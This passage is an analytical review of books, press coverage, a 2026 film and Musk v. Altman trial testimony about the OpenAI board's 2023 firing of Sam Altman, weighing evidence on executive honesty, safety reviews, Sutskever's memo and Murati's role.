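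His main complaint was about how the excerpt begins. Hagey opens with a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing, where the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman about effective altruists inside OpenAI. Thiel tells him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, has "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Mowshowitz accepts that Thiel said this, but objects that it was false and had nothing to do with why the board acted, and that people who read only the first part of the article would get the wrong explanation. He allows only that stories like Thiel's may have made Altman paranoid enough to go after Toner.

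He was right to worry. The Decoder's report on the excerpt focused on Thiel's warning and the friction between safety advocates and the company's commercial side. TBPN Digest listed the fund, the approvals and the India test, then concluded that "some of the same safety concerns Thiel had flagged" had driven the board.

That conclusion is wrong as a summary of Hagey, but Mowshowitz separates honesty from safety a little too neatly. Two of Hagey's best examples are about safety reviews. A director with no interest in AI risk would also object to being told that three features had been approved when only one had, but might never have asked to see the documents.

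Ronan Farrow investigated Altman for The New Yorker. In an interview published as *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, he praised both Hagey and Hao but said there had been no definitive understanding of the firing before his own article. He had that article to promote, but neither book could show readers the underlying documents.

### *Empire of AI*

For *Empire of AI*, Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees. OpenAI and Altman refused to take part. She had first covered the company for MIT Technology Review and, according to Penguin Random House's page for the book, initially thought OpenAI were "the good guys".

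The Atlantic ran an adaptation in May 2025, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes it at length. The adaptation opens in the summer of 2023, with Sutskever telling new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence (AGI). He reasoned that the core scientists would need protection because governments would badly want the technology. Three people, one of whom was in the room, told Hao that he talked about a bunker. Much of the coverage led with this anecdote, but it is better evidence of Sutskever's state of mind than of anything Altman did.

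The passages on why Sutskever turned against Altman are more useful. People familiar with his thinking told Hao he worried that Altman's behaviour was slowing down research and ruining the company's chances of making sound decisions about safety. According to the article, as quoted by Slashdot, he told the three independent directors that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The directors had already learned of the breach of the safety board's rules and other matters on which Altman had not been forthcoming.

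Murati's complaints in Hao's account overlap with those in Hagey's. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) summarises the concern she shared with Sutskever as Altman's fixation on paying the bills at the expense of transparency. Hao also supports the Post's report that senior executives had complained of abuse, and adds that most of them stressed that they couldn't trust what Altman said. In her account, he seemed to keep lying even while directors were confronting him about it.

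Hao puts more weight on ideology than Hagey does. Introducing an interview with her, Big Think said that the book's opening chapter attributes the firing to a rift over whether OpenAI needed to become a for-profit business. The tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons* (2025), describes the two camps as Doomers, who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and Boomers, who wanted to build it as fast as possible. Many Doomers felt that Altman had turned work they did for safety's sake into commercial products. In their eyes, Hao writes, this made him "a pathological liar, a manipulative abuser, and his own threat to humanity".

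This passage suggests how the two rival explanations of the crisis could both be partly true. Hao says that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as more than ordinary executive scheming, because he thought the fate of humanity might depend on it. Sutskever's remark about the button follows the same reasoning. Shading the truth is familiar behaviour in a Silicon Valley chief executive, but it is intolerable if you expect his company to build something that could end civilisation rather than just a good chatbot. This explanation is better supported for Sutskever than for D'Angelo, about whose beliefs there is far less evidence.

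The "empire" in Hao's title refers to her argument that a few huge companies now take data, cheap labour, energy and water from the rest of the world, much as colonial powers took what they wanted, and justify it with talk of progress. On that view, who won the boardroom fight matters less than how few people took part in it. She writes that Doomers and Boomers were "preaching from the same bible", since both thought AGI was coming and both wanted their own side to control it. The Atlantic adaptation ends by calling the crisis a power struggle among "a tiny handful of Silicon Valley elites". That is a fair criticism of how OpenAI was governed, but it doesn't explain why four directors voted as they did on 16 November.

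### Two verdicts on the same facts

Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's account and often adds to it. Both books identify Murati and Sutskever as the instigators of the firing, whereas much of the early coverage had blamed Toner and McCauley. Their agreement may not be fully independent confirmation, because few people knew what the directors had heard, and Hao and Hagey presumably talked to many of the same ones.

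Hagey and Hao had very different access to Altman, which affected both books. Transformer thought Hagey was sometimes too quick to give him the last word, particularly about the agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising OpenAI. Hao treated that affair as another case of Altman lying. The Economist thought that her lack of access made her book sharper. It also meant that the book lacked Altman's replies. That matters at least for the Startup Fund, because readers need to know that he took no fees, however bad the rest of the story looks.

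The Economist also thought that Hagey seemed to believe the end justified the means, because she attributes some of Altman's behaviour to a dislike of conflict and to the Valley's habit of moving fast. That seems harsh, given how much damaging material she published. Transformer read *The Optimist* as a damning portrait of a man whose dishonesty went back to his first start-up. It preferred Hagey's book to Hao's, finding Hao's reporting exemplary but her polemics scattered and her comparisons with slavery distasteful. The Economist liked both books but agreed that the colonial comparison went too far.

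Hagey and Hao both present the case against Altman as much stronger than the plan for removing him. They differ mostly in how much sympathy they show the directors. In Hagey's account, the directors kept silent to protect Murati, which makes their silence look like misjudged loyalty. In Hao's, the board's failure to explain itself frightened the staff, and Sutskever lost his resolve almost at once and began pleading with the other directors to reconsider. Hetzner and Ivanova took from Hao's book that Sutskever and Murati had moved too slowly and failed to win over other key executives.

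### The film

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* dramatizes these events with invented scenes and dialogue, so it is not evidence of what happened. Simon Rich, a comic writer, wrote the screenplay, and there is no sign that he adapted it from either book or an article. The cast includes Andrew Garfield as Altman, Yura Borisov as Sutskever, Monica Barbaro as Murati, Ike Barinholtz as Elon Musk and Mark Rylance as Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who taught Sutskever.

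Amazon MGM was going to distribute the film but dropped it in June 2026, after Amazon made a deal with OpenAI. The studio may have wanted to avoid embarrassing a partner. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins* (2026) suggests that the unflattering portrait of Altman may have "ruffled some feathers" there. Amazon MGM could also have had a commercial reason, since Guadagnino's previous film for the studio, *After the Hunt*, had done poorly in cinemas. The timing makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. Neon, an independent distributor, bought the film. It premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October and is due in US cinemas on 25 December 2026.

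Garfield plays Altman as an entertaining villain. The A.V. Club compares him to a James Bond villain. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, was reminded of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, with the "dirtbag party boy" now in charge of humanity's future. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, calls the performance diabolical. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026) describes a more nuanced portrayal. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found the film both exhilarating and despairing. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) was less enthusiastic, as its subtitle, "Doesn't Make a Bigger Splash", suggests.

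Sutskever is the hero of "Artificial". The film follows him from Google, where he feels undervalued, to OpenAI and then to the confrontation with Altman, compressing about a decade into the story of one friendship that goes wrong. The A.V. Club describes the character as so painfully earnest that he can't lie, even with the company's future at stake. The real Sutskever sent the directors self-deleting emails and, according to Hagey, had been waiting for the board to be ready to act. In the review's plot summary, his conscience drives the break with Altman, which seems to leave Murati with much less to do than in either book.

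In the film, Altman also helps recruit Sutskever. He and a sceptical Musk both court him, whereas Hetzner and Ivanova mention only Musk, who they say recruited him personally. Rylance's Hinton is already holding Sutskever back over safety at Google, years before the real Hinton became known in 2023 for his warnings about AI.

The film's largest change is to the motive. Guadagnino and Rich present Altman as a man who chose speed over safety, which leads to his clash with Sutskever. This gives the film a clear moral conflict and is easier to film than a dispute about whether a committee had approved one feature or three, but it is close to the explanation that the board ruled out in its memo of 19 November 2023.

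## Sworn testimony, internal documents and the points in dispute

The people at the centre of the crisis began answering questions about it under oath nearly two years later, in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. Lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025 in a deposition, which is sworn questioning outside court. He and Altman testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026, and the jury watched recorded depositions of Murati, Toner and McCauley. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and made no finding about Altman's firing.

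Musk's lawyers used the firing to try to make the jury distrust Altman. Tech Brew reports that one of them, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy" and reminded him of what Murati and McCauley had said. OpenAI's lawyers tried to make the directors who fired him look hasty and too close to a competitor. Together, the two sides drew out much more information about the firing than either would have alone.

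In April 2026, shortly before the trial, The New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation. They had interviewed more than 100 people, spoken to Altman several times, and read both the Sutskever memos and notes that Dario Amodei had kept about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them as writing that the documents amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single damning incident. Amodei had left OpenAI long before the crisis and runs a rival company, so his notes show that complaints about Altman were old, but not why the board acted in 2023.

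### How far to trust the new evidence

The length of Sutskever's memo about Altman is unclear. In the deposition he agreed that it ran to 52 pages, while The New Yorker describes about 70 pages of material. The page numbers of the court exhibit fit the lower figure. The second page is numbered 529, so a 52-page document would end at 579, and the lawyers discussed pages up to 570. Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman, and the magazine may have counted the two together, but nobody has confirmed that. Musk's lawyers didn't have the Brockman memo at the time of the deposition, and Sutskever's lawyer said they had never asked for it.

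Sutskever had also forgotten a good deal, including when the directors had asked him for the memo and exactly what they had said. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his share of OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI's chief executive, but he stood by his accusations, which makes them somewhat more credible.

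His lawyer objected repeatedly and told him not to put a value on his stake. The court reporter once stopped the session because the lawyers were talking over each other. The published transcript consists of excerpts, and one ends just after Molo asks why the board took Altman back.

News reports of testimony can introduce further errors. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" among executives. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she used the same words about Musk. The first version is more likely to be right, because Murati had complained to Altman in writing about "chaos and churn" in 2022.

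### Who began it

In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live coverage of the trial, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report Toner's testimony that the starting point was Sutskever contacting her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever's testimony supports that. He said he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because replacing him hadn't seemed feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and departures in 2023 created that majority.

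Hagey's Journal article on the firing was an exhibit in Sutskever's deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy read parts of it to him. He confirmed that he had waited for the right board dynamics, as the article reported, but corrected a sentence saying he had expected the employees to cheer. He had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He said he had never spoken to Hagey for the article and didn't know who had, so she could only have learned of his private expectations second-hand.

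However, Sutskever also said that the independent directors asked him to write the memo. After he had talked with them about Altman, one or all of them asked whether he had screenshots. He thought D'Angelo was the most likely to have asked. Reuters reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, but also wrote in the same story that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for a year. His deposition fits the second description much better. He seems to have collected the evidence late and at the directors' request.

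Sutskever approached the directors first, and they asked him for written evidence. He sent it only to the three of them. He said that if Altman had found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memos as disappearing emails because he was afraid they would leak.

### Murati's part

Hagey and Hao had both named Murati as a main source of the complaints, but the deposition shows how heavily the memo depended on her. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from her, including texts between Brockman and Altman. The memo's claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour also came from Murati, who told Sutskever she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati had also told him that Stripe, the payments company where Brockman used to work, had essentially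 fired Brockman. Sutskever included that claim without asking Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had fully believed what Murati told him.

The memo listed several people the directors could talk to, including the research executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever did not recall any discussion of following up. Toner testified that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. WilmerHale had reached much the same conclusion in 2024.

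Most of the fifty-two pages of screenshots had passed through one person, which makes the case against Altman weaker than their bulk suggests. Hagey's story of the human resources chief sitting in on Murati's meetings with Altman also appears in the memo, under a heading about "subtle retaliation". The overlap shows that Hagey's sources knew the material, but it doesn't independently confirm the retaliation. The directors did have some evidence of their own, such as what they had learned about the startup fund and the unapproved GPT-4 features.

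Murati's complaints predated the crisis by more than a year. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of criticisms dated 30 September 2022, which Murati apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that constant pressure to change priorities was wearing the company out, and that she didn't want to hear about Altman's concerns from other people. In her deposition she stood by the criticisms and called them "completely management related".

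It is hard to establish whether Murati wanted Altman removed. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", but in 2024 she had denied wanting him fired. These accounts can both be true, since she could have discussed it without agreeing. After the firing she worked to get Altman back, and her signature was the first on the employee letter. She testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process could not be trusted.

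Toner said that Murati was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not see that her own support would have legitimised it. In Toner's words, Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and had not realised "that she was the wind". The remark is self-serving, because the directors had made the mistake of promoting Murati without first securing her support.

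Murati's texts to Altman complicate the story that the board never explained its decision to her. In one of 78 messages the two exchanged over 14 hours, she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. In the same exchange she described his replacement, Emmett Shear, as "rando twitch guy". Field places this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, which cannot be local time, because Fortune had reported Shear's appointment hours before. The exhibit probably uses Universal Time, which would make it Sunday evening in San Francisco. Murati may well not have known the board's reasons on Friday, as earlier accounts said, but she had heard them by Sunday night.

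### What Altman said about McCauley

Altman reportedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley denied it, and OpenAI said Altman remembered the conversations differently. Field and Lopatto's description of the trial evidence matches those earlier reports.

Eddy also asked Sutskever about Toner's paper, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever said he had found it a strange thing for her to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He said he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and had expressed support for it "at least at one point", but he didn't remember the specifics of that conversation.

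Altman therefore had some reason to think that at least one other director agreed with him about Toner, but that doesn't show he told the truth about McCauley. The Journal reported that Sutskever was urging directors to fire Altman in early October, and Toner placed Altman's campaign against her late in the month. If both are right, Sutskever was already working against Altman when he agreed with him about Toner. He may have agreed only to hide what he was doing, or he may have meant it.

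McCauley's denial is first-hand and firm, and the directors evidently believed her. But the remark came up in private conversation, and nobody has produced a recording or message containing it. Altman most likely told Sutskever something of the kind. It is still unclear whether he made it up or exaggerated something McCauley had said.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

The memo had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The accusation was that Altman had misreported Jason Kwon's view to Murati. Kwon had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and the DSB was the safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. The dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had to go through the DSB.

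Sutskever had little firsthand knowledge of this. All the screenshots in the section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it, though at the time he had thought he knew. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

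Murati, who had first-hand knowledge, testified that she checked with Kwon after talking to Altman, and that what the two men were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

Molo gave the jury a harsher version in which, according to Piedmont Exedra, Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. When Molo put this to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were right, and Murati's testimony contradicts the claim that the model was released without a safety review.

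The remaining claim is narrower but still serious. Murati testified that Altman and Kwon gave her incompatible accounts of a safety matter, and that she found out only because she checked. Her testimony doesn't establish why the two accounts differed, and Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, a lawyer. The episode resembles Hagey's report about the GPT-4 features, in which Toner also found the discrepancy by checking.

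### The call with Anthropic

After firing Altman, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, the company Toner's paper had praised. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. They then held a call with several people from Anthropic, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The discussions ended "extremely briefly" afterwards because Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever didn't know what they were.

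Drew's story in The Information, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, opens with Anthropic's "excitement". Sutskever used that word in his deposition, but he mentioned the practical challenges along with it. He said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", he said, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

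Toner publicly disputed this as soon as the transcript came out. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post saying she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disagreeing that the other directors had supported a merger. The institute's summary says Sutskever named her as the person who suggested it, but he testified that he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

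In the deposition that the jury later saw, Toner confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A director could honestly say that without supporting the idea, and Sutskever, who hated it, could easily have mistaken willingness to discuss it for enthusiasm.

OpenAI's lawyers had reason to dwell on the episode. In questioning Sutskever, Eddy traced Toner's connections through Open Philanthropy to Holden Karnofsky, who had long been associated with it, and to his wife, Daniela Amodei. Eddy was implying that Toner had tried to hand the company to her friends. But the timing is evidence against a plan. The proposal came up after the firing, when the company had no settled leader and its staff were in revolt, and it was abandoned within days. There is no evidence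 that anyone raised it before the vote. It is still unclear who made the first contact, though people at Anthropic could presumably settle that.

### Safety, honesty or power

In their testimony, the directors described problems with Altman's honesty and with board oversight of him. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Newsday. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which included resistance to oversight, lies, and what senior staff were telling the board. She also said that employees had started to copy Altman's dishonesty. One entry in The Verge's live coverage gave the startup fund as the primary reason, a simpler explanation than any Toner gave.

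Some outside support came from Shivon Zilis, who had left the board in early 2023. She testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern when ChatGPT came out without any notice to the directors. Toner remembered being less shocked, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis is not a disinterested witness, because she has children with Musk and his side called her. Several of her answers in court also differed from her deposition. Still, she and Toner agree that the board had no notice of the release.

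Safety still comes up repeatedly in the evidence. While Murati was trying to bring Altman back, she texted him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted the creation of safe AGI among those goals. Their point was that a man who misleads colleagues shouldn't control a technology this dangerous. Neither was describing a dispute about a particular model or the pace of research. On that reading, the board was accurate when it insisted in its memo of 19 November that the firing was "not about product safety", but it left out why dishonesty mattered so much to some of the people involved.

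There was certainly a struggle for power too. Altman wanted Toner gone, and the two camps were deadlocked over who should fill the empty seats. Sutskever waited until he could count a majority against Altman. The struggle explains the timing very well, since Sutskever would probably have kept his opinion of Altman to himself for longer if the board had not shrunk in 2023. It explains the motive less well, because he and the independent directors did little to secure power for themselves. They had not made sure of support from the staff, the investors or even their own interim chief executive.

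By 2025 Sutskever seemed to expect less of anyone who might end up in charge of AGI. He told Eddy that such a person would most likely be very good at power, and that choosing among the candidates would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".
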